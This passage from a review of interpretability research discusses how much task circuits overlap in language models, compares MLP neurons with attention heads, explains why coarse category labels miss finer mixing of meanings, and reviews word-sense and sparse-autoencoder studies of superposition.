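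The median overlap between two tasks was only 0.11. It was 0.15 between two tasks about form and 0.11 between a task about form and one about use. But every MLP block appeared in every circuit, and nearly all the connections shared by every task ran between MLP blocks. Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone". It extends through all depths of the model, so it is not just an early stage that prepares the input. Excluding it at least halved the size of each circuit, but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

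An overlap of 0.11 is higher than it looks, because the circuits differ in size. The circuit for subject–verb agreement contains 0.71% of the model's connections, and the one for a task about coloured objects contains 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their overlap would be only 0.24. Random circuits of these sizes would overlap by about 0.006.

### Why an MLP block is shared but its neurons are not

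The results are compatible because the studies count units of very different sizes. An MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B contains 8,192 neurons. If addition depends on 80 of them and a science question on 80 others, both tasks use the block but share no neurons.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a task uses each small unit with a probability of 1 in 1,000, independently of every other task, and a larger unit counts as used if the task uses any part of it. The expected overlap between two tasks is then 0.0005 for single neurons, about 0.06 for heads made of 128 small units, and almost 1 for MLP blocks of 8,192 neurons. The tasks appear to share nearly every MLP block but few heads, even though they are unrelated. Real circuit methods estimate the size of a unit's effect instead of checking whether any part of it is used, but a block that combines thousands of neurons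 still has more opportunities to affect the answer than a head does.

The six tasks share 14 MLP blocks partly because each circuit includes most of the model's MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuit for addition includes all 28, and the other five circuits include about 16 to 21 each. If the same number of blocks were chosen at random for each circuit, all six tasks would still share about three. Circuits in Gemma 2 models have even less room to differ. A circuit for one example in the 2-billion-parameter version has about 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 such blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 have at least 22 in common.

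*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats the analysis with single MLP neurons as the units, and most of the overlap disappears. The remaining overlap is at most 0.19 for any pair of tasks in any model, except for the two sets of science questions, which come from the same benchmark and overlap by 0.35 to 0.56. This agrees with RACE's low overlap for MLP neurons. The study does not analyze single attention channels in the same way, so it cannot confirm RACE's higher figure for attention.

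The overlap in neurons is low but still above chance. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the addition circuit has about 850 of the model's 239,616 neurons, and the other circuits have about 2,440 on average. Random sets of these sizes would share about 9 neurons, but the real circuits share 25.

The neurons also vary from one example of a task to the next, so the low overlap between tasks doesn't mean that the model divides its neurons neatly by task. A task's circuit covers a median of 88.6% of the components selected for a single example, but only 3.9% of the neurons. Two additions may therefore involve largely different neurons, just as an addition and a science question may.

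The scoring method affects the circuit even more than the task does. The study uses two methods for estimating a unit's effect, and the circuits they find for the same task have an overlap of only 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. With one of the methods, component circuits for different tasks have an average overlap of 0.56.

### Silencing one task's units

A unit that scores high for two tasks may not be needed for both. Researchers test this by silencing the units selected for one task and measuring how well the model does on the others.

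In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the effects of silencing circuits match how much the circuits overlap. Silencing a task's own component circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than silencing another task's component circuit. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 points. With the other scoring method, the differences were 5.4 points for component circuits and 26.8 for neuron circuits. The conclusions also held when the researchers replaced activations with their average values instead of zero, which makes it less likely that accuracy fell because the replacement values don't normally occur in the model.

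Both levels had exceptions. Removing the components that belonged to the addition circuit but not to another task's circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition but only 25% on the other tasks, so some whole components are fairly specific. Silencing the neuron circuit for identifying who received an object did not change accuracy on that task.

Hanna and colleagues ran the reverse test. They kept one task's circuit, replaced all other values with those from the altered text, and measured how well the model did on another task, on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance. The median was 0.11 between two tasks about form and 0.14 between two about use, but only 0.01 and 0.05 between the groups. Circuits therefore worked better on other tasks in their own group, though the scores were low. The overlaps between circuits show no such division, so circuits can support similar tasks without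 consisting of the same connections.

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, silenced units, including both MLP neurons and attention channels, in seven models with up to 20 billion parameters. They used three sets of multiple-choice questions on Chinese, American and Swiss law, and tasks in mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. For each task, they estimated how much the probability of the right answer would fall without each unit, then set the 0.5% of units with the largest estimated drops to zero.

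Accuracy on that task usually fell almost to zero. On the mathematics problems, for example, Qwen3-14B went from 86% to 0.2%, compared with 85% after they silenced the same number of random units. The effect on the other six tasks varied widely between models:

| Model | Units in each task's set | Units in all seven sets | Effect of one task's set on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,570 | 2,055 (37%) | Most collapse, except with the mathematics set |
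| Olmo-3-7B | 5,488 | 1,078 (20%) | Most collapse, except with the mathematics and American law sets |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9,338 | 1,310 (14%) | Mostly small |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4,945 | 359 (7%) | Mostly small |
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 (6%) | Nearly all collapse |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 (6%) | Nearly all collapse |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | Mostly small |

If the sets were chosen at random, almost no unit would be in all seven. But the number of shared units does not predict how much silencing one task's set damages the other tasks. In Gemma-3-12B, silencing any task's set also silences the 1,310 shared units, yet the model can still do most of the other tasks reasonably well, even though the shared units score highly for them. In Qwen3-8B, the shared units are only 6% of each set, but leaving them active confined most of the damage to the task whose other units were silenced. The same was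 true of the other models in which most tasks had collapsed.

The selected units also don't support a general rule that tasks share attention units more than MLP units. Onami and colleagues found the influential units mainly among the query and key channels of attention in both Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, but Llama has the largest proportion of shared units of all seven models, and GPT-OSS has none.

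The collapses are hard to interpret as a loss of legal or medical reasoning. Silencing the common-sense task's units lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy on that task from 87% to 0.8%. The task offers two options, so a model that had lost only the relevant knowledge would still be right about half the time by guessing. Qwen3-14B had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form. Some of the original scores have the same problem. Gemma-4-E4B scored 0.8% on this task before the researchers silenced anything, and Qwen3-8B's score on Swiss law rose from 14% to 44% when they silenced random units. The results also depend on the cut-off, since silencing the top 1% reduced scores on nearly all tasks to almost zero.

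Wang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that a few shared MLP neurons can be very important. The researchers silenced the five units in each layer that ranked highest on Python problems, this time without first excluding units that also rank highly on general text. Silencing MLP neurons raised perplexity by 264% on Python, 170% on mathematics and 741% on Wikipedia. Silencing attention channels raised it by 30%, 26% and 6%. The top MLP neurons for code were even more important for ordinary text, although MLP sets overlap less than attention sets. When the researchers excluded units that ranked highly on general text, silencing 1% of the MLP neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia by less than 3%.

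The method may cause part of the damage seen with the unfiltered neurons. Hanna and colleagues warn that unusually large units are easy to mistake for task-specific ones, and that zeroing them can disrupt a model whatever their function.

### Specialised neurons and general functions

Siam and colleagues found that performance collapsed when they pruned the most task-specific neurons. As a control, they also pruned two different random selections of neurons. For every model and at every pruning level, accuracy was lower with either random selection than when they pruned the least specific neurons. The difference in activity between tasks is therefore a useful guide to which neurons a task needs.

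However, neurons with low scores were also necessary. After Siam and colleagues deleted the 30% of neurons least specific to mathematics in a 7-billion-parameter model, the model still solved 69% of the problems. But it repeated itself or failed to stop in 99.7% of its responses, often after giving the correct answer. Ending a response is part of every task, so a score based on differences between tasks is likely to miss the neurons responsible for it.

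Brief fine-tuning repaired much of the damage. At 35% pruning, it raised accuracy from 58% to 74% and reduced the share of runaway responses from nearly 100% to 18%. The remaining weights could therefore take over part of what the deleted neurons had done, so the damage right after pruning overstates how much the task depends on those neurons.

Kabakibo and colleagues' loading experiments gave less consistent results. They used a method that chooses neurons for each prompt from those in memory. On a question-answering test, their 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered 11.6% of questions exactly when the highest-ranked neurons were loaded, compared with 0.3% when the loaded neurons were chosen at random. For a Qwen model of similar size, the scores were 35.7% and 29.7%. Neither comparison tests whether neurons chosen for one task would serve another equally well.

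Tasks can also share units because their prompts have the same format. In four of the models that Onami and colleagues tested, the units for legal questions overlap substantially with those for medicine and physical common sense, and all five tasks involved are multiple-choice. With one of the two scoring methods in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the component circuits for questions about coloured objects and for science questions overlap by 0.46 to 0.86. These two tasks require quite different knowledge, but in both the model has to pick a labelled answer.

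Format may also explain a result from RACE. Silencing the five MLP neurons per layer that ranked highest on Python problems lowered accuracy on those problems only from 82% to 74%. On another standard set of Python problems, which presents its tasks differently, accuracy fell from 84% to zero. If these neurons were responsible for programming in general, accuracy should have fallen by similar amounts on both sets.

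Ranking units on a narrower category of code selects different units. Wang and colleagues collected 1,000 Python statements containing *comprehensions*, compact expressions that build one list or similar collection from another. Silencing the ten top-ranked units per layer for these statements reduced the number of solutions containing a comprehension from 55 to 16 on the first set of problems. Silencing the ten top-ranked units per layer for Python problems as a whole reduced it only to 44. Both rankings excluded units that also ranked highly on Wikipedia text. Most of the remaining solutions with comprehensions were correct, but some of the altered model's programs contained broken attempts, such as an expression that squares a number but omits the list it comes from.

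## What can task overlap tell us about finer mixing?

Comparing a neuron's responses to mathematics and code can show whether they differ, but not whether the neuron distinguishes algebra from geometry. Information theory allows an exact account of what this comparison leaves out.

### Information about a category and information within it

Let *N* be a neuron that is either on or off, *F* the fine feature present in the input, and *C* the broad category of the input. The mutual information *I*(*N*; *F*) is the average number of bits by which knowing *F* reduces uncertainty about *N*. If every fine feature belongs to one category, then

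*I*(*N*; *F*) = *I*(*N*; *C*) + *I*(*N*; *F* | *C*)

The last term is the neuron's information about the feature within a category, averaged over categories. The equation follows from the chain rule for mutual information, which *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) derives from a similar rule for entropy. By the chain rule, the right-hand side is the information that *N* carries about *C* and *F* together. Since *F* determines *C*, this equals the information that *N* carries about *F* alone.

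A study that labels its inputs only by category can measure the first term but not the second. If 3,000 equally common fine features are divided evenly among three categories, identifying a feature takes 11.6 bits, and the category provides only 1.6 of them.

In *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same split to train image classifiers. They prove that two networks can carry the same total information about their inputs but different amounts within categories. They therefore add a separate penalty for within-category information, to suppress irrelevant details such as the imaging conditions of a medical scan. For a study of fine meanings, this within-category information is the part of interest.

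The first term can be misleading, as a small example shows. Suppose each text is about algebra, geometry, loops or recursion, and these four topics are equally common. The first two belong to mathematics and the last two to code. Half the texts on each topic contain a full stop. *F* records both the topic and whether there is a full stop, so that the equation remains valid.

| The neuron fires for | Bits about the category | Bits within categories | How it looks in a comparison of categories |
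|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra and geometry | 1 | 0 | Specialised |
| Algebra and loops | 0 | 1 | General |
| Algebra alone | 0.31 | 0.5 | Weakly specialised |
| Full stops | 0 | 1 | General |

The value of 0.31 is calculated as follows. A neuron that fires for a quarter of texts has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The neuron is always off for texts about code, which leaves no uncertainty, and on for half of the texts about mathematics, which leaves 1 bit. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so knowing the category removes 0.31 bits.

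The only neuron dedicated to one topic therefore scores lower than the one that mixes algebra with geometry. But the second neuron could also be seen as having a single meaning, mathematics. It mixes features only if the model represents algebra and geometry separately, and we can't determine that from category labels.

Measuring the second term is not enough to identify mixing either. The neuron that responds to algebra and loops has the same score as the neuron that responds to full stops, although only the first has two meanings. To distinguish them, a researcher has to check whether each neuron responds to the same thing in mathematics as in code.

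Real models contain neurons like the one for full stops. Arora and colleagues describe one that fires on plural nouns across languages and another that fires before forms of the verb "be" in any language. Both would count as shared in a comparison of English and Russian text, even though neither would be mixing meanings.

### How overlap can reverse a ranking

Overlap between categories can overstate mixing, because a neuron with a single meaning that many categories use counts as shared. It can also understate mixing, because a neuron that combines several topics within one category counts as specialised. If attention and MLP layers differ in how much information they carry about format and position, these errors can make the less mixed layer type look more mixed.

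Suppose an attention layer has 100 units with one meaning each. Of these, 40 track format or position and are active in both mathematics and code, 30 track topics in mathematics, and 30 track topics in code. The overlap is 40/100, or 0.4. Suppose also that an MLP layer has 10 format neurons, which are active in both categories, and 90 topic neurons, each of which responds to two unrelated topics within mathematics or two within code. Its overlap is 10/100, or 0.1. Attention looks four times as mixed by this measure, even though only the MLP layer has neurons that mix unrelated meanings.

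Wang and colleagues found higher task overlap in attention, and they suggest that task-specific signals are more entangled with general functions there. But the overlap could be just as high if separate channels handled the general functions, and many attention heads do track position or attend to the start of the text.

Measures that compare whole activation patterns can also produce a false ranking. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) show in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that standard similarity scores depend on how tightly two networks pack their features and on which features they share. Assuming random directions and uncorrelated features, two networks that each pack the same 1,000 features into 100 dimensions have an expected similarity of about 0.09. The expected similarity is higher, about 0.17, for two networks with 500 dimensions each that share only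 half of their 1,000 features. A head has far fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons, so a raw similarity score could rank them in the wrong order.

Using few labels can also make neurons look more selective. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which searches models of tabular data for neurons dedicated to single concepts, warns that its selectivity score tends to rise when the list of concepts is shorter. The score also leaves out any concept not on the list.

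Researchers also can't safely use broad categories to decide where to look for finer distinctions. If they first selected the neurons that respond more to mathematics than to code, they would discard the neuron for algebra and loops, which carries one bit of information about the topic within each category. *Heterogeneous Redistribution of Facial Subcategory Information Within and Outside the Face-Selective Domain* reports a parallel in the visual cortex of macaques, where activity distinguishing faces from other objects forms a cluster, but activity distinguishing the species, view or identity of a face extends beyond it.

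### Questions that broad categories can answer

Broad categories suit broad practical questions. An engineer pruning a model for mathematics needs to know which neurons mathematics depends on, and a neuron that mixes algebra with geometry is worth keeping. Broad categories also suit choosing which neurons to load for one task, as Kabakibo and colleagues do.

Overlap and specialisation are still different criteria here. The neuron for algebra and loops is equally active in mathematics and code. A score based on the difference in activity between the two, like the one Siam and colleagues used, would therefore mark it for deletion, even though it is necessary for algebra.

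Broad categories can also help predict the side effects of an intervention. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer, then disrupted those neurons while the model did other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on tasks from the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks from other domains.

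The size of these drops depends on the method. Han and colleagues replaced each activation with its value from a version of the problem with a different answer, which pushes the model towards a mistake. In one 32-billion-parameter model, this lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, while setting the same neurons to zero lowered it by 6.2. Both methods did much less damage in other domains, so the conclusion about side effects holds.

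### Using labels at two levels

The most direct repair is to use *nested labels*, which give each input both a broad category and a finer one inside it. An early example from image recognition is *Intraclass clustering* (2021), which uses a dataset with 20 broad classes of five narrower classes each, such as flowers divided into orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. It measures how well a neuron in a network trained on the broad classes separates one narrow class from the rest of its broad class:

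(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / (*σ*₁ + *σ*₂)

Here, for example, *μ*₁ and *σ*₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's input on roses, and *μ*₂ and *σ*₂ are the same for other flowers. A neuron that responds equally to all flowers scores zero, even if it separates flowers from fish well.

Han and colleagues' tasks also form two levels, and the overlap between them depends on how many neurons count as important:

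| Neurons kept for each task | Overlap within a domain | Overlap between domains | Ratio | Chance overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

Han and colleagues say the ratio falls partly because larger sets overlap more by chance. But chance overlap is only 2.6% at the widest cut-off, and subtracting it raises the ratio only to about 1.5. The domains therefore seem to be separated mainly in the neurons with the strongest effects.

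The finer labels also reveal differences within a domain. A Jaccard overlap of 12.9% between two sets of equal size means that they share about 23% of their neurons, so two tasks from the same domain have mostly different top neurons. Part of this difference may only reflect the variation between examples of a single task that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found.

In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) used much finer labels within a single category, Python code. For each of 188 elements of the language, such as the "for" loop, he generated prompts that contain the element and others that contain the same word in a different role, such as "for" in a comment. He divided each MLP neuron's activations by their usual spread at similar positions in ordinary code, then subtracted the neuron's average on the second set of prompts from its average on the first. The 5% of neurons with the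 largest differences are the element's *carriers*.

In the 1.5-billion-parameter model he studied, "for" at the start of a loop and "for" inside a comprehension share about a quarter of their carriers. The overlap would be 5% by chance, and it is 87% between two separately generated sets of prompts for the same element. Labelling both uses as code would hide this difference. However, the comparison prompts for loops include comprehensions, so the subtraction removes part of any response the two uses share, and a quarter may understate how many neurons respond to both.

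Wilam's results also suggest that a sensible hierarchy of labels may not match the model's own. When he grouped elements by the carriers they shared, the groups reflected distinctions such as exceptions versus functions, but not the grammatical distinction between statements and expressions. The statement "global" and the function "globals" were one of the closest pairs from different groups. They do related jobs but are also spelled almost the same, so the model could be responding to meaning, spelling or both.

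### Matching format and vocabulary

Nested labels work best when the texts differ as little as possible beyond the distinction being studied. Han and colleagues compare pairs of problems such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =", which have the same format and number of tokens but different answers. A neuron that responds only to the format has the same activation on both and gets a score of zero.

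Matching within pairs does not match the tasks to one another. Seven of the nine physical-reasoning tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the question. Neurons that help the model choose between the answers in those examples could raise the overlap within this domain even if they have nothing to do with physics.

Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words. To test whether this explains the result, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by neuron overlap and compared the groups with the four domains, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. These groups scored 0.78, while groups based on prompt similarity, as measured by a separate language model, scored only 0.39. When they held that similarity constant, tasks in the same domain still overlapped more than tasks in different domains, by 0.14 standard deviations. The difference was 0.38 to 0.47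 when they held simpler measures of similarity constant instead, so similarity of meaning probably accounts for part of the result.

Wilam also tried to match the surrounding code. Real loops tend to appear near certain other statements, so his two sets of prompts were supposed to contain each of these statements about equally often. For the eight elements where this applied, the largest mismatch ranged from 19 to 68 percentage points, above the planned limit of 15. Correcting the mismatch changed which neurons counted as carriers of "with" statements, but not which counted as carriers of "for" loops.

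Results can also depend on the token position at which neurons are scored. Han and colleagues score neurons only at the last token before the answer, which keeps the comparison clean but may miss neurons that matter earlier or later. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of such a choice by silencing the top 1% of MLP neurons for Python problems, again leaving out general-purpose ones. Accuracy on those problems fell from 82% to 3% when they ranked neurons using every token the model generated, but only to 70% when they used only the first.

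### Measuring what remains once the category is known

A researcher can also estimate the second term of the equation directly. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) trains two simple classifiers to predict a property, one from baseline information alone and the other from the baseline together with the model's activations. The difference in their performance estimates how much the activations add.

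The baseline was the word's identity, and the main property was its part of speech. In the language model RoBERTa, a standard comparison suggested that information about parts of speech fades in later layers. The conditional comparison showed that what fades is mostly information the word alone already provides, while information from the context lasts much longer.

A study of finer mixing would use the category label as the baseline and the fine feature as the property. In the four-topic example, the neuron for algebra and geometry would add nothing to the baseline, while the neuron for algebra and loops would add one bit. The method also suits attention, because a linear classifier given a head's whole output can perform equally well whichever coordinates the head uses. A fair comparison would pair a 128-dimensional head with a group of 128 neurons, since a single neuron supplies only one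 number.

Results reported at several levels of detail need a further control, because merging labels makes some results look better automatically. *Predicting Cognitive Tasks from Single-Channel EEG through Task-Semantic Alignment* (2026) describes a classifier that uses a recording of brain activity to identify which of 20 tasks a person is doing. When the researchers merged the tasks into 15, 13 or 8 groups, confusing two tasks in the same group no longer counted as an error, so accuracy could not fall. They therefore compared each grouping with 10,000 random groupings that had the same group sizes. Han and colleagues used a similar control. They shuffled the domain labels 10,000 times and found that the real domains separated the neurons far better than the shuffled ones.

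Studying smaller units does not remove the need for finer labels. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also repeats its analysis of one model using sparse autoencoder features. Silencing a task's own features did more damage than silencing another task's. The difference was 28.3% of the original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons. But the paper compared all its units, from whole heads to single features, on the same six tasks, so a feature that mixed two meanings within one task would still have looked specific to that task.

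Han and colleagues and Wilam measured only MLP neurons, so their finer labels and matched prompts have not yet produced a comparison with attention.

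## What do tests at the level of word senses and single features find?

Words with several meanings allow a direct test of fine distinctions in meaning, because the spelling stays the same while the meaning changes. A neuron that fires on "bank" in sentences about both loans and rivers may be mixing two concepts, or it may only be responding to the word itself. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa try to separate these explanations. They mainly study MLP neurons but repeat the test on attention outputs, so their work is relevant to whether findings carry over from MLP layers to attention and from broad categories to individual meanings.

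### Same word or same meaning

They chose 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses each, from a collection of sentences in which people had marked the sense of every word. They then compared pairs of sentences of four kinds:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" as a lender, twice | "bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| Different word | "bank" and a synonym | "bank" and an unrelated word |

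For each pair, they measured how similar an MLP layer's activations are at the word in question, using nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Activations were most similar for pairs that share both word and meaning, and least similar for unrelated pairs. In between, they were always more similar for the same word in two senses than for two synonyms, so sharing a spelling makes activations more alike than sharing a meaning does. In the 70-billion-parameter model, for instance, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for one word in two senses and 0.076 for synonyms.

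Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the result in a *lexical contribution ratio*:

*R*_lex = (*S*_word − *S*_meaning) / (*S*_both − *S*_neither)

Here *S*_word is the average similarity of pairs that share only the word, *S*_meaning is the average for pairs that share only the meaning, and so on. If a shared word adds *f* to the similarity and a shared meaning adds *m*, the numerator is *f* − *m* and the denominator is *f* + *m*. The word's share of the overlap is therefore (1 + *R*_lex)/2, not *R*_lex itself. A ratio of zero would mean that word and meaning contribute equally.

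| Model | *R*_lex, first layer | *R*_lex, last layer | Word's share, first layer | Word's share, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 87% | 65% |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.21 | 83% | 60% |
| ELECTRA | 0.69 | 0.54 | 84% | 77% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.91 | 0.29 | 96% | 64% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.91 | 0.26 | 96% | 63% |

These shares are approximate because the two contributions are only roughly additive. The ratio also falls unevenly. In ELECTRA, it drops to 0.25 in the middle layers before rising again.

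Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the models do more than inherit the effect from their token vectors, because the ratio is higher in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 and similar models than in the vectors. In GPT-2 the difference is small, 0.74 against 0.71, and the ratio in every later layer is lower than both. A token has the same vector in every sentence, so it seems more likely that the model starts from the word and gradually adds information about its meaning from the context. Ait Hou and Hwa do not deny that this process is useful, but they argue that such overlap should not count as evidence of superposition.

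### What single neurons and dictionary entries separate

To find neurons that distinguish a word's senses, the researchers took the difference between a neuron's average activations on the two senses and divided it by the standard deviation within each sense. They call a neuron sense-selective if the result is above 2 and sense-blind if it is below 0.5. In each layer of GPT-2, between 0.7% and 0.9% of neurons were selective. The highest share in any model was 1.8%, in the first layer of Pythia-1B.

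Some of these neurons may have passed by chance. The words had as few as five sentences per sense, and with samples that small, about 1.3% of neurons with normally distributed activations would exceed 2 even if none responded to meaning. With ten sentences per sense, close to the average here, only 0.03% would.

A layer with few selective neurons can still separate word senses well. On a second set of 20 words from Wikipedia, a classifier identified the sense 89.8% of the time using the most selective quarter of GPT-2's neurons and 88.3% of the time using all of them. It still reached 83.6% using only sense-blind neurons, which barely distinguish the senses individually but can do so together, much as three neurons jointly identify "social security".

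Silencing experiments gave mixed support for the selective neurons' role. Silencing the neurons for one of a word's two senses raised GPT-2's perplexity by 2.62 on sentences using that sense and by 0.10 on sentences using the other. Silencing the neurons for the other sense raised perplexity on its sentences by only 0.55, a smaller change than the 0.64 drop from silencing random neurons.

The practical gain is also slight. *ROME* is a method for changing a fact by rewriting the weights of an MLP layer. When Ait Hou and Hwa restricted its edits to sense-selective neurons, a score for how well the edit leaves the word's other sense unchanged rose from 0.519 to 0.540. Editing only sense-blind neurons gave 0.512.

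They also corrected a standard polysemanticity score for the influence of word form. After the correction, 6.5% of the neurons originally flagged as polysemantic in one middle layer of GPT-2 were no longer flagged, and the average over all layers was 10.4%. They consider these figures a lower bound because the correction covers only the 50 strongest detectors of each word. But about nine in ten remained flagged, so word form has not been shown to explain most of the mixing in MLPs.

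Sparse autoencoders do not remove the effect. Among the dictionary entries that are active on an ambiguous word, 18% to 36% respond about equally to both senses, and a dictionary with 128,000 entries did no better than one with 32,000. But an entry can respond equally to both senses without representing the word itself. For example, an entry for plural nouns should respond equally to both kinds of "banks". The researchers' example responds alike to both senses of 232 words and is active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it almost certainly doesn't detect any one spelling. The percentages are best read as an upper limit on how many entries track word forms.

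### The same test on attention outputs

In an appendix, Ait Hou and Hwa apply the four-way comparison to the joined outputs of all heads in a layer. The ordering is the same at every layer of every model, and in early layers *R*_lex is close to its value in the MLPs. This is the most direct evidence available that a finding about fine meaning in MLP layers also holds in attention. The result depends little on the arbitrary coordinates inside each head, because rotating them leaves the cosine unchanged.

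The appendix reports only these two results and gives no figures for individual layers. It includes no classification of heads as selective or blind, no experiment that silences heads, and no comparison of the ratio in later attention layers with that in the MLPs. Because the measure combines all heads, it cannot distinguish a layer in which every head handles both senses from one in which some heads handle the word and others its context.

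The result could also be expected because a head at the word "bank" can attend to "bank" itself as well as to "river" or "loan". The information it moves from "bank" will be similar in both senses, while the information from the context will differ. A fairer test would split each head's output by the token it came from.

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) used pairs such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb" to search two Pythia models for heads that attend from the noun to the word that determines its meaning. In the model with 14 million parameters, one head gave that word 76% of its attention. When they inserted "sort of" before the noun, the head attended to "of" instead, so it mostly attends to the previous token. Another head in the same layer kept attending to the adjective. When a verb determined the meaning, as in "swung the bat", largely different heads attended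 to it.

The 410-million-parameter model had a few heads that found the informative word whatever its position or part of speech, but disabling such heads had little effect. Rivière and Trott measured how well the distances between a model's representations of a noun predict people's judgements of how related its uses are. In the small model, disabling the candidate heads lowered this score by 21 percentage points more, relative to the intact model, than disabling other heads in the same layer. In the larger model, the average effect was below one point and disappeared by the last layer. The researchers suggest that the larger model's heads overlap in function, since it has 384 heads and the small model has 24.

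A head that attends to whichever word settles the meaning does so for both senses, so its attention pattern would look the same for each even if the head helps to separate them. The head moves different information for each sense, but this study did not examine that information. It also did not test whether the same heads attend to "marinated" in "marinated pork", where nothing is ambiguous.

### Related features do not pack at random

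Synonyms have more similar activations than unrelated words, which would not be expected if a model spread its features out as evenly as possible. The small networks of Prieto and colleagues, in which words that often occur together take overlapping directions, show how such overlap can help. The features are the 10,000 most common words in Wikipedia text, excluding words such as "the". As in the earlier toy networks, the readout for a word is the ReLU of the sum of the squared length of the word's vector (if the word is present), its overlaps with the other words present, and an offset. When one word is present, a positive overlap therefore raises the readout for a word that often occurs with it, and that word is likely to be present too.

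For example, suppose "Christmas" has a squared length of 0.5, an overlap of 0.3 with "December" and 0.2 with "snow", and an offset of −0.3. A passage with all three words gives a readout of 0.7 for "Christmas", while the word alone gives 0.2. "December" alone gives zero, so the offset prevents a false positive. The trained network represented "Beatles" in this way, and the surrounding words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained it.

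Besides clusters of related words, this arrangement can produce cycles. January shares more passages with December and February than with August, and the directions for the twelve months form a circle. The directions for "Christmas" and "summer" align with those of the months they occur with. If a passage mentions every month, the months' contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel.

Such overlap is most useful when the network has few dimensions or when training penalises large weights. Giving each of *n* words its own direction of length one requires a total squared length of *n*. If the network projects the data onto the *m* dimensions in which the words vary together most, the total is *m*. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the second total is one fiftieth of the first. Prieto and colleagues saw clear clusters at 200 dimensions and weaker ones at 800, but the clear clusters returned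 when they penalised large weights.

Representations can form a visible pattern without superposition. When Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, its representations formed a map, although no pair of cities occurred together more often than any other. The calculation required each city's two coordinates, which fit in two dimensions without superposition.

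Large models show signs of similar clustering. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries with up to 34 million entries on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet. The entries closest to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge are for other sights in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz. Entries for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are farther away.

If directions overlap most among related meanings, much of the mixing will be within broad categories, and comparisons between categories cannot detect it. Word senses may overlap for a different reason. A passage seldom uses "bank" in both senses, so the similarity that Ait Hou and Hwa measured probably comes from the shared spelling.

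Overlap among related features can also make edits less precise. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) inserted a sparse autoencoder into a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and retrained both on mathematics problems, with or without a penalty on overlap between dictionary directions. Without the penalty, the directions did not become perpendicular. The researchers then replaced the dictionary entry for one male first name with the entry for another. The new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without a penalty, and the model solved about as many problems either way. Because the penalty changed the model as well as the dictionary, the experiment does not measure how much the model's original features interfered.

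### Why there is no agreed finest level

A count of how many meanings share a neuron or a head depends on how finely one divides meanings. Dictionaries do not provide a fixed division, because one entry can become several in a larger dictionary, an effect called *feature splitting*. Bricken and colleagues found that an entry for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, became three entries in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one entry for San Francisco in a dictionary of 1 million entries, two in one of 4 million and eleven in one of 34 million.

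This is partly because larger dictionaries have room for rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion active entries. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but their largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of them.

The training objective also rewards narrow entries. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and each shape, needs two to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, needs only one. Training penalises active entries, so it favours the nine-entry dictionary even though the network itself represents colour and shape separately.

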